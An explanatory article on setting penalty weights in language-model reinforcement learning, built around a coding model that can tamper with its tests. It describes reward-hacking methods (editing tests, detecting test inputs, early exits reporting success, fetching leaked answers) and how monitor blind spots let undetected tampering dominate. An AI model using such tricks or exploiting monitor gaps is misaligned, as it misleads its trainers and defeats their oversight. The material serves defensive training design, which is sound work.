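# Setting penalties in model training so that compliance pays better than misbehaviour

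## What a penalty term does in training

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training that comes after the model has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to a set of tasks, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. To discourage a behaviour, a designer can add a penalty that subtracts an amount from the score of any answer that shows it. The penalty works only if the unwanted answer ends up scoring below the answer the designer wanted, which even a large penalty may not achieve.

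### From scores to changed behaviour

The model being trained is called the *policy*. More exactly, the policy is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to every possible output for a given prompt. The *reward* is the number that the scoring procedure gives an output. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a whole task, which matters when a task has rewards at several points. For a single answer with a single score, the return equals the reward.

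Each round of training samples outputs from the policy, scores them and then changes the model's weights. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, reduces the change to one expression. With the advantage A as the measure of how good an output was, it reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the model's weights and π(a | s) is the probability of output a given prompt s. The gradient term gives the direction to move the weights to make this output more likely. The *advantage* A is the output's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of other outputs for the same prompt. The step makes the output more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and it is larger the further A is from zero. The effect of a reward therefore depends on the baseline. For example,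 a reward of 0.4 makes an output more likely when the baseline is 0.2 and less likely when it is 0.7.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*, takes this idea literally. It samples a group of outputs for one prompt and scores each against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Xiaomi used GRPO to train its open-weight models of autumn 2026. According to its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), each batch held 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, about 25,000 attempts in all.

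A *KL penalty*, by contrast, grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the model, saved before reinforcement learning began. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance. The penalty's weight, β, controls how much of the starting behaviour survives training. The penalty applies whether the new behaviour is good or bad, and Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models now switch it off, so a designer cannot rely on it to suppress any particular misbehaviour.

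The penalties discussed here target a behaviour. They need a *monitor*, which is a rule, a classifier or another model that flags outputs, and a *penalty weight*, λ, which is the amount subtracted from the reward for each flagged output.

### A coding model that can edit its own tests

Suppose a model has to repair a bug in a software project. Its score usually comes from running a set of tests on the project afterwards. The tests stand in for what the designer really wants, which is a correct repair. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists several known ways to pass without repairing anything: changing or deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or ending the program early with a signal that reports success. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

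In the running example, the model has three options. An honest attempt at the repair earns 0.4 on average, because the bug is hard and many attempts fail. Tampering with the tests earns 1.0, and refusing the task earns 0. These figures are invented, but the situation is not unusual. The honest attempt is the *compliant output* and tampering is the *undesired output*. Their *task rewards*, the scores before any penalty or credit, are 0.4 and 1.0. The *reward gap*, Δ, is the difference between them, 0.6.

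Now the designer adds a penalty of 0.5 for tampering. We assume for the moment that the monitor catches every case and never flags anything else. The penalty halves the reward for tampering, but tampering still earns 0.5, compared with 0.4 for honest work.

| Output | Task reward | After 0.5 off tampering only | After 0.5 off every output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Test tampering | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
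| Refusal | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

It helps to see what the algorithm does with these numbers. Take a group of four answers: two honest attempts at 0.4 each, one case of tampering and one refusal. Without a penalty the mean is 0.45. Tampering lies 0.55 above it and each honest attempt 0.05 below, so the update makes honest work slightly *less* likely, though nobody has found fault with it. With the penalty the mean drops to 0.325. Tampering now lies only 0.175 above, and the honest attempts have moved to 0.075 above. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales these distances without changing their signs or their order.)

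Honest work scored above the mean only because the refusal pulled the mean down, but a designer who looked at the training run at this point might well conclude that the penalty was working. As training makes refusals rare, the groups contain only scores of 0.4 and 0.5. The mean then falls between the two, and every honest attempt is below it again. Given enough rounds, and nothing else to stop it, the policy switches to tampering.

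The last column of the table shows the opposite case. There the designer takes 0.5 off everything. The mean of the same group of four falls by 0.5 too, from 0.45 to −0.05, and the distances from the mean are exactly what they were with no penalty at all. Tampering is 0.55 above, honest work 0.05 below. Nor does this depend on GRPO's habit of subtracting the group mean. For any amount b that is the same for all outputs to a prompt, the expected contribution to the update is

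$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \;=\; b \, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \;=\; b\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0,$$

since the probabilities of all outputs always add up to one and cannot all rise or fall together. Lambert gives this identity as the reason why a baseline can steady the training signal without changing its expected direction. For penalties it has a less welcome consequence: a deduction that lands on every output alike has no average effect on which of them training favours, however large it is. A monitor that flagged honest work as often as tampering would produce just such a deduction on average.

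Negative scores are misleading for the same reason. In the last column, honest work scores below zero but gets the same update as when it scored 0.4.

### Gross penalty and net payoff

The distinction between gross penalty and net payoff explains both cases. The *gross penalty* is the expected penalty on an undesired output, regardless of what that output gains or what the alternatives earn. The *net payoff* of an output is its task reward, plus any credit the designer gives for good conduct, minus its expected penalties. Training responds to differences in net payoff between the outputs that the policy actually produces. The gross penalty is 0.5 in both right-hand columns, but tampering's net payoff exceeds that of honest work by 0.1 in one and by the full 0.6 in the other.

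Here, the "value" of an output for the model means its net payoff, the score training uses to select outputs. Whether a model also comes to want reward is a separate question. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that trained agents will not primarily value the reward signal itself.

Training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the designer intended it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. They had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire,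 rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. DeepMind (2020) later described the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to help an agent along the way, which had changed the best behaviour from racing to circling.

The boat's reward included no penalty, but if one had been too small, circling would still have scored higher than finishing the race. With the human average set at 100 and the agent's at 120, a collision penalty that took 10 points per game from the circling boat would have left it at 110. If boats that finish the race also collide occasionally, the penalty would have lowered their scores too, and the circling boat's lead would have shrunk by less than 10 points.

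A single video game from 2016 is weak evidence of how often designers make this mistake when something is at stake. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for it in research on self-driving cars. They calculated the return that published reward functions would give to two imaginary trips: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. All nine favoured driving over staying parked even at a crash rate 2,000 times the team's estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, though one of them came from work on a racing game, where road standards do not apply.

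No one needed to train a car to discover this. The comparison takes two trips and some addition.

### The order of the work

Before setting a penalty, the designer lists the options open to the model and compares their net payoffs. The designer then sets the penalty, implements it, and checks the result.

The list has to include refusal and any other shortcuts, as well as the compliant output and the misbehaviour that prompted the exercise. Refusal can become the best option once everything else is penalised, and different shortcuts can earn very different rewards. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, a developer of open-weight models, reviewed the full records of a coding model's attempts at software repairs. The team found test tampering in 3.69 percent of attempts, and those attempts passed 47.29 percent of the time, compared with 59.99 percent for all attempts. In 4.32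 percent of attempts, the model fetched a ready-made solution, and those attempts passed 72.34 percent of the time. A designer who focused only on test tampering might have left the shortcut with the higher pass rate unaddressed.

However, these are associations across many tasks, and the second step requires comparing the rewards of different options on the *same* task. If a model tampers mostly where its honest attempts are failing, tampering can have a below-average pass rate overall and still bring more reward than honest attempts on those tasks. The running example is such a task.

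The penalty is set third because its size depends on the gap found in the comparison. Designers commonly choose the reward first and adjust it later. Knox and colleagues corresponded with the designers behind eight of the driving papers, and all eight described trial and error, in which they chose a reward, trained with it, watched the behaviour, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This tends to catch gross failures, but it also fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training run, and Knox and colleagues suspect that the final run is usually longer than the trial runs. The group of four answers above shows the danger, since honest work looked safe there only until the refusals had gone.

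A penalty's effect depends on how it is implemented. The Qwen Team's monitor reads the commands, network accesses and file edits behind each attempt, and penalises the text the model produced if that record matches a known high-risk pattern. For part of its coding tasks, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* uses a blunter method. When a grading model confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, it sets that attempt's reward to zero before computing the group's mean. This amounts to a penalty equal to the reward the shortcut had earned. In the running example, it would take 1.0 off tampering and leave it at 0, below honest work and level with refusal. The designer does not have to estimate the gap, at least for the cases the grader confirms.

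Checking whether a penalty works requires a measure other than the reward, because the reward can keep rising while the work gets worse. In the Qwen Team's run without the monitor, the share of attempts that passed the tests stayed high, while the share that passed without a shortcut fell sharply late in training. With the monitor and its penalty in place, passes that involved a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Passes without one rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. But these figures count only the shortcuts that the monitor flagged, so a trick it missed would have been counted as honest work. To catch more of these tricks, the team had a model review samples of new attempts after each stretch of training and added the recurring tricks to the monitor's list.

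Knox and colleagues suggest taking an attempt that contains the undesired behaviour, writing a version that removes the behaviour and changes as little else as possible, and comparing the returns of the two. For the coding model, this means comparing the same session with and without the edit to the tests. If the session with the edit still scores higher, the penalty is too small or the monitor is not applying it.

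## How large a penalty must be for a single choice

If the monitor never erred, any penalty above the reward gap of 0.6 would give honest work a higher net reward than tampering. Real monitors miss some tampering and flag some honest work, and both errors raise the required penalty.

### The net payoff condition

Two rates describe these errors. The *detection rate*, t, is the share of undesired outputs that the monitor flags, and the *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of compliant outputs that it flags. Suppose the coding model's monitor flags 80 percent of tampering (t = 0.8) and 30 percent of honest attempts (f = 0.3). This false alarm rate is high but plausible, because honest repairs often add or change tests, and a crude monitor might treat any edit to a test file as suspicious.

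Let R_C and R_U be the task rewards of the compliant and the undesired output. Each flag costs λ, so on average the two outputs net

$$\text{compliant: } R_C - \lambda f \qquad\qquad \text{undesired: } R_U - \lambda t$$

The compliant output wins if the first quantity is larger. With the penalties on one side and the task rewards on the other, this becomes

$$\lambda\,(t - f) \;>\; \Delta, \qquad \text{where } \Delta = R_U - R_C.$$

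In the example, 0.5λ has to exceed 0.6, so λ has to exceed 1.2.

A designer can easily forget f and check only that the expected penalty for tampering, λt, exceeds the gain from it, Δ. The designer would then conclude that any λ above 0.75 is enough. The table shows how this test of the gross penalty goes wrong.

| λ | Expected penalty on tampering | Tampering nets | Honest attempt nets |
|---|---|---|---|
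| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.175 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.05 |

At λ = 1 tampering can expect to lose 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 it gains. It still wins, by 0.2 to 0.1, because false alarms have taken 0.3 off honest work. The gross test in effect compares tampering under the monitor with honest work in a world without one. (In the last row honest work beats tampering but has fallen below refusal, which earns 0, so λ has an upper limit as well as a lower one.)

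The error grows as t approaches f. If the detection rate t drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the gross test's threshold doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, but the true threshold rises from 1.2 to 6. If t falls to 0.3, equal to f, no penalty works, just as the flat deduction from every output had no effect. If t falls below f, raising λ only increases tampering's advantage over compliance.

### The same comparison in law enforcement

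Economists worked out this comparison for thieves and speeding drivers long before anyone trained a language model. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. For an offence that brings in Y, with a probability p of conviction and a fine F, the expected utility is

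$$EU = p\,U(Y - F) + (1 - p)\,U(Y).$$

For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, the expression reduces to Y − pF. Training that maximises average reward is risk neutral in the same sense, with t in place of p and λ in place of F.

In the risk-neutral case, only the product pF matters. Becker concluded that, because catching offenders costs money, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and fine them enormously. The equivalent in training is a monitor that checks one session in a hundred and a penalty of just over 60 (0.6 divided by 0.01). In theory, this works if the monitor never flags honest work, but if it flags even one honest session in a hundred, t equals f and no penalty is large enough.

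Becker's comparison was already a net one, since he set the offence against the person's other options. But wrongful punishment hardly figured in it. "Nuisance arrests" appear as one item in a catch-all variable, alongside legal income and willingness to break the law. Ivan Png modelled both kinds of judicial error explicitly in 1986. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, credit him with the result that they state as follows, for a gain g from the crime, a probability ε₁ of convicting an innocent person and a probability ε₂ of acquitting a guilty one. A risk-neutral person stays honest if

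$$\frac{F}{g} \;>\; \frac{1}{1 - \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2}.$$

Here ε₁ is the false alarm rate f and ε₂ is the miss rate 1 − t, so the denominator is t − f and the inequality is the same as the net payoff condition. An older rule for setting damages multiplies the harm by one over the probability that a court holds the injurer liable, which is the same calculation as the gross test. In the coding example, that rule multiplies the gap by 1.25, but the correct multiplier is 2.

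Missed detections and false alarms therefore weaken deterrence equally. Either a ten-point drop in detection (to t = 0.7) or a ten-point rise in false alarms (to f = 0.4) raises the threshold from 1.2 to 1.5.

According to old courtroom wisdom, the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's framework, this can be true only if offenders like risk. False alarms provide another reason, even without a taste for risk, because a larger penalty also falls on honest attempts that the monitor flags, while better detection does not if the false-alarm rate f is unchanged. Starting from the tie at λ = 1.2, raising the penalty by 10 percent puts honest work ahead by 0.06, while raising the detection rate by 10 percent puts it ahead by 0.096.

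Rizzolli and Stanca tested the prediction on 48 students in Milan. Each student started with 10 euros and could take another 10 from a stranger, at the risk of a 10-euro fine. When every thief and nobody else was fined, so that stealing broke even, 29.2 percent stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3 percent stole. When every thief was fined but so were half of the honest students, 86.5 percent stole. In the last two conditions, stealing left a student 5 euros better off on average than honesty did.

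Wrongful fines seemed to deter stealing slightly less than missed ones, and a second study with 144 new students widened the difference, with 91.7 percent stealing under wrongful fines and 75.0 percent under missed ones. But Rizzolli and Stanca had also run versions with different starting sums, which change how much a risk-averse person minds a loss. In those versions the order reversed, to 77.8 against 94.4 percent. So the difference came from the students' attitude to risk, which has no counterpart in an algorithm that maximises average reward. The experiment supports the direction of Png's effect in people playing for small sums, but it doesn't help in choosing the size of λ.

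### Which false alarms count

Some wrongful penalties don't weaken deterrence. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, distinguishes mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity. A radar that overestimates a driver's speed makes a mistake about the act, which reduces the benefit of driving slowly. A camera that misreads number plates makes a mistake about identity. It may send a driver someone else's fine whether or not the driver was speeding, so the risk lowers the payoffs of speeding and driving slowly equally and doesn't affect the choice between them.

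The second kind of mistake can also occur in training systems. A logging fault, for example, might attach penalties to the wrong sessions, so that 30 percent of all sessions lose an extra λ regardless of their content. If the monitor has no other false alarms, tampering loses 1.1λ on average and honest work loses 0.3λ. The difference is 0.8λ, so the gross test's threshold of 0.75 is correct here. If the system can take λ off a session only once, some stray penalties fall on tampering sessions that would have lost λ anyway. Tampering sessions then lose λ in 86 percent of cases and honest ones in 30 percent, which raises the threshold to 1.07. The designer therefore has to measure how often each kind of output loses reward, whatever the cause.

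A designer might try to make up for a poor monitor by replacing its flag with a suspicion score and penalising high scores more heavily than low ones. In *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, Chakraborty and McAfee studied the limits of this approach. They start from the penalties a regulator would impose on each behaviour if it could see behaviour directly, and ask whether a schedule based on a noisy signal can give a risk-neutral person the same expected penalties. When behaviours and signals are finite in number, it can if and only if any two mixtures of behaviour that the regulator would penalise differently on average also produce different distributions of signals. If two behaviours produce the same distribution of signals, no schedule can give them different expected penalties.

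For two outputs and a monitor that either flags or does not, their condition comes down to t ≠ f. (When t is below f, a penalty on *unflagged* outputs would work, though a designer with such a monitor would do better to find out what is wrong with it.) The charges themselves are then the solution of two equations. Suppose the designer wants honest work to lose nothing on average and tampering to lose exactly the gap of 0.6. With x as the charge for a flag and z as the charge for no flag,

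$$0.3x + 0.7z = 0, \qquad 0.8x + 0.2z = 0.6,$$

which gives x = 0.84 and z = −0.36. The designer takes 0.84 off flagged outputs and *pays* 0.36 for unflagged ones. As Chakraborty and McAfee report, Png had found the same for courts that err in both directions: the right scheme needs a subsidy as well as a penalty. The distance between the two charges is 1.20, the same threshold as before, so the subsidy does nothing to the contest between honesty and tampering. It does keep honest work at 0.4, when the plain penalty would have dragged it down to 0.04.

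So far the choice has been between two options. Lando points out that with more options, the fear of a wrongful penalty can push people towards extra care. A driver unsure of the radar may stay well below the limit. The coding model may also have a cautious way of working honestly that never touches the test files. Suppose this lowers its reward from 0.4 to 0.35 but attracts false alarms only 10 percent of the time. At λ = 1 the cautious attempt nets 0.25, ahead of tampering at 0.2 and the ordinary honest attempt at 0.1. The threshold for λ drops from 1.2 to 0.93. False alarms that honest work can avoid are therefore less of a problem than the overall rate suggests, provided the designer is happy with the cautious version.

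### What a KL penalty leaves behind

So far the output with the higher net payoff has won outright. A KL penalty, the charge for drifting from the starting model, changes this. Training then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where r(y) is the net payoff of output y and π₀ is the starting policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to one, gives the optimum:

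$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

The exponential is never zero, so every output that the starting model could produce keeps some probability. For tampering and honest work, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi^*(U)}{\pi^*(C)} = \frac{\pi_0(U)}{\pi_0(C)}\; e^{-m/\beta}, \qquad m = \lambda(t-f) - \Delta.$$

The margin m is how far honest work leads after penalties. The net payoff condition only requires m to be positive. To make tampering rare, m has to be several times β. With β = 0.1, equal starting probabilities and refusal left out, the optimum looks like this:

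| λ | Margin m | Share of outputs that tamper |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.1 | 73% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 18% |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.09% |

A designer who wants to limit tampering to one case per thousand honest attempts needs a margin of 0.1 × ln 1000, which is 0.69. The penalty then has to be (0.6 + 0.69)/0.5, or about 2.6, more than twice the threshold of 1.2.

The penalty λ can be smaller if the starting model already tampers rarely. If it tampers once for every hundred honest attempts, training only has to cut the ratio by another factor of ten, and λ = 1.66 is enough. A weaker KL penalty also lowers the λ required. With β = 0.01 and equal starting probabilities, λ = 1.34 is enough. With no KL penalty, any λ above 1.2 would eventually eliminate tampering.

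"Eventually" here means once training reaches its optimum, and for rare outputs it may not get there. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that standard methods directly lower an output's probability only when the model samples it. If the model tampers in one attempt per thousand, less than 2 percent of groups of 16 attempts, the size Xiaomi used, will contain any tampering. In the other groups, the penalty has no direct effect. Tampering can still become less likely indirectly, as other outputs gain probability or as the model generalises from similar outputs that scored badly.

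Zhao and colleagues showed the effect on a very small scale. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and rewarded completions that a classifier judged non-toxic. With so few possible completions, they could calculate the total probability of the bad ones exactly. Standard methods cut it quickly at first and then made little further progress. They then trained a second model to find the low-scoring completions that the first was most likely to produce, so that each update could make those less likely directly. The probability of bad completions kept falling, to a much lower level, at almost the same average reward. Each training step needed about twice the computation, so for a fair comparison they gave their method half as many updates. Writing two tokens is far simpler than repairing software, but the mechanism should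 matter more in larger tasks, where there are many more ways to misbehave rarely.

### Random misses and fixed blind spots

A detection rate of 0.8 can arise in two ways. The monitor might read a random 80 percent of sessions and recognise tampering whenever it reads it. Every act of tampering then runs the same risk and nets 1.0 − 0.8λ on average, as the calculations so far have assumed. Alternatively, the monitor might read every session but look only for edits to test files. If a fifth of the tampering consists of programs that exit early with a signal of success, the monitor never detects that fifth, and those outputs keep their full reward of 1.0 at any λ.

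The penalty cannot discourage the escaping outputs. Their detection rate is 0, so the net payoff condition would require 0 − f to be positive, which it never is. In Chakraborty and McAfee's terms, an early exit and an unflagged honest repair produce the same signal, so no schedule based on that signal can treat them differently. The average detection rate of 0.8 hid this because it pooled outputs that the monitor always catches with outputs that it never does.

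The KL formula gives the consequences. Suppose the false alarms are fixed too, so that the same 30 percent of honest outputs always draw a flag. As λ grows, flagged outputs of both kinds disappear. What remains is a fifth of the tampering, at 1.0, and seven tenths of the honest work, at 0.4. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, their ratio is

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{1.0/0.1}}{0.7\,e^{0.4/0.1}} \;=\; \frac{0.2}{0.7}\,e^{6} \;\approx\; 115.$$

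Under an unlimited penalty, tampering outnumbers unflagged honest work by about 115 to 1. With no penalty, the ratio of tampering to honest work would have been e⁶, or about 403 to 1, so even an unlimited penalty improves it only by a factor of 3.5. A penalty of λ = 2.6 already removes nearly all flagged outputs, so raising it further changes little. With random misses, the same penalty left tampering in less than one output in a thousand, even though both monitors would have had the same measured t and f when training began.

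A smaller β makes this case worse, although it made the random case easier. Halving β to 0.05 raises the ratio from 115 to about 46,500, because the policy can shift further toward the highest-scoring behaviour, which here is tampering that the monitor cannot detect.

Improving the monitor would help, but the improvement would have to be very large. At β = 0.1, the blind spot has to shrink from 20 percent of tampering to 0.17 percent just to make the two outputs equally likely. Reducing tampering to one case per thousand honest outputs would require a blind spot of less than two in a million.

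Most real monitors probably miss some tampering at random and some because of blind spots. A designer can get some idea of the mixture by submitting the same tampered session to the monitor several times. If the verdict changes, the miss was at least partly random. If the monitor passes the session every time, the designer has found a blind spot, and the remedy is to extend the monitor, as the Qwen Team did when it added recurring tricks to its list. A detection rate that falls during training is another sign of a blind spot, since the policy moves towards outputs the monitor misses. Measuring the rate once, on the starting model's outputs, will not reveal this fall.

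The figure of 115 also assumes that every honest attempt earns 0.4 and every act of tampering earns 1.0. That would be roughly right if attempts earned partial credit, or if the model could not learn which repairs would pass. Suppose instead that attempts score either 1.0 or 0, and that training can pick out the four in ten that pass. A correct repair then earns as much as tampering, so the reward gap between them is zero. If flags fall equally on good and bad repairs, the ratio of tampering to correct repairs becomes 0.2/(0.7 × 0.4), or about 0.71 to 1. Even in this favourable case, tampering would make up about 42 percent of the outputs, and a larger λ would not reduce that share. A real model will fall between the two cases, since it can learn to write better repairs but cannot know in advance which ones will pass.

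## How large a penalty must be when behaviour takes many steps

Coding models usually work in long sessions, and a violation early in a session can raise the score at many later steps. The penalty has to outweigh all of those later gains.

Suppose the coding model has 20 repairs to make in one session, and the same test runner scores each of them. Honest work earns 0.4 per repair on average. If the model rewrites the runner before the first repair, it earns 1.0 on every one. The monitor never makes a mistake, but the model edits the runner only once, so it receives only one penalty. A penalty of 0.7 would be enough for a single repair, where tampering gains 0.6. Over 20 repairs, tampering gains 12, which leaves the model 11.3 ahead after the penalty.

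Timing also matters, because reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the *discount factor*. At γ = 0.99, the gain from tampering shrinks a little, to 10.9, and an immediate penalty must exceed that. If the flag comes from an audit one step after the last repair, the penalty is discounted to 82 percent of its full value, and the threshold rises to 13.4. With the earlier unreliable monitor (t − f = 0.5), both thresholds double.

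The designer has to compare whole courses of action, usually by using the *Q-value* of each action in a given state. This is the expected return from taking that action and then acting optimally from then on. A penalty is large enough if every compliant action has a higher Q-value than every undesired one.

### Violations that take time to arrive

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a penalty large enough that compliance scores better than misbehaviour for any task rewards within known limits. In their example, a car is heading for a pedestrian too fast to stop in time. It has not hit anyone yet, but the collision is already certain. They call such a state *irrecoverable* and assume that a violation follows within H steps of entering one. For the car, H is the time it takes to stop.

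Let the task reward at each step lie between r_min and r_max, and let each action have one certain outcome. After a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state and pays a charge c at every step for ever. The best that an unsafe action can hope for is the maximum reward for H steps, followed by the charge:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{\max} - \sum_{k=H}^{\infty}\gamma^k c \;=\; \frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - c\,\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

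A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations indefinitely. Even if it then earns the minimum at every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). The charge is large enough if the first quantity is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for c gives

$$c \;>\; \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the thresholds are:

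| Steps before the violation (H) | Charge per step, for ever | Equivalent single payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 22.3 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

A penalty of 0.11 is small compared with rewards of up to 1, but the agent incurs it at every step from then on. At γ = 0.99, a penalty repeated forever adds up to 100 times a single penalty, after discounting. If training sessions end at the first violation, the agent is penalised only once, so the designer has to use the amount in the last column. Anyone who applies the formula for repeated penalties in that case will set the penalty 100 times too low.

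The bound is conservative because it compares the best possible outcome of a violation with the worst possible outcome of safe behaviour. For the session of 20 repairs, it gives a single penalty of 22.3, though 13.4 would be enough. The bound is higher because it allows for honest work that earns nothing, while honest work in the example earns 0.4.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots. The violation was a fall for three of them and the head touching the ground for the other. They used γ = 0.99 and H = 10, and recalculated the penalty after every episode from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. They report competitive rewards with fewer violations than several other safety methods. Their algorithm also learned to predict the robot's movements and trained on steps simulated from those predictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's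 size.

The standard versions of three of these tasks give the robot a constant "alive bonus" for each step it stays up. The team removed this bonus because it already rewards safety, since a robot that falls loses all its future bonuses. Task rewards can contain an unlabelled penalty like this one, and a designer who overlooks it will misjudge how much more penalty is needed.

The assumption about H is harder to defend for coding. A model might leave a security hole that nobody exploits until months after the session. A penalty for the break-in would come too late to affect training, so the designer would have to penalise the insecure code itself when a reviewer finds it.

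*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that, under stated conditions, some finite penalty always makes the best policy for the task also respect the safety constraint. Any larger penalty works as well, though the smallest one is often impossible to compute. An enormous penalty can still be a poor choice, because the result concerns the policy that training would eventually reach if penalties fell only on real failures. False alarms impose large penalties on honest work, and even an accurate large penalty can slow training down.

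### Uncertain outcomes and the Minmax penalty

Sometimes even careful behaviour has a small chance of ending in a violation. The best a penalty can then do is to make the model choose the lowest risk available. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, call the smallest penalty that does this for any task rewards the *Minmax penalty*. They consider tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and they replace the reward for entering an unsafe one. Their formula for the new reward is

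$$\bar R_{\mathrm{MIN}} = \min\left\{R_{\mathrm{MIN}},\; (R_{\mathrm{MIN}} - R_{\mathrm{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\},$$

where R_MIN and R_MAX are the limits of the task reward per step. The *diameter*, D, is the longest time, in expected steps, that a policy can take to reach an end state, counting only policies that are sure to reach one. The *controllability*, C, is the smallest non-zero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of ending safely.

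A reckless policy can gain at most D(R_MAX − R_MIN) over D steps, and it raises the probability of a violation by at least C. The penalty multiplied by C must exceed that total gain. This is the inequality for a single choice, with C replacing t − f and the largest possible gain replacing Δ.

An invented example with four states shows the calculation. The states are the start, a halfway point, a safe finish and a violation. The careful route goes from the start through the halfway point to the finish and never fails. The shortcut goes straight from the start to the finish, but one time in five it ends in the violation instead. Task rewards lie between −1 and 0 per step. The longest route takes two steps, so D = 2. The two routes differ by 0.2 in their chance of ending safely, so C = 0.2. The formula gives a penalty of −1 × 2/0.2, or −10.

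Let x be the reward for landing in the violation. The value of x that is actually needed depends on what the two routes cost:

| Task rewards | Shortcut averages | Careful route earns | Careful route wins if x is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only careful steps cost 1 | 0.2x | −2 | −10 |
| Every step costs 1 | −0.8 + 0.2x | −2 | −6 |
| Only the shortcut costs 1 | −0.8 + 0.2x | 0 | 4 |

The first row is the worst case, and the formula matches it exactly. In the second row, where every step gives a reward of −1, a value of −7 is enough. In the last row, the task reward already makes the careful route the better choice, so the designer needs no penalty at all. These two rows contradict the original claim by Nangue Tasse and colleagues that any value milder than the formula's would leave the best policy unsafe, *whatever* the task rewards. In the 2024 version, they claim only that the Minmax penalty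 lies between a lower and an upper bound, and that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

For a language model, C is the weak point of the formula. If two possible policies differ in risk by one in a thousand, a two-step task with the same rewards requires a penalty of 2,000. If the policies can also mix their actions in any proportion, the differences can be arbitrarily small and the formula gives no finite penalty.

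Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty in a small chain of their own and found that too small a penalty could produce unsafe behaviour, while too large a penalty could lengthen training. Large penalties can slow training partly because of how learners average their experience. Suppose a learner moves its estimate of a state's value a tenth of the way towards each new result. If ordinary results are 0, one violation at −10 pulls the estimate from 0 to −1, and it takes 22 ordinary results to bring it back to within 0.1 of 0. After one violation at −1,000, it takes 66. In the meantime, the learner may avoid a good route because of one accident.

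The right penalty for a large task is hard to calculate, so Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, have the agent estimate one as it learns. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and the penalty is the difference between them, so the designer has nothing to tune.

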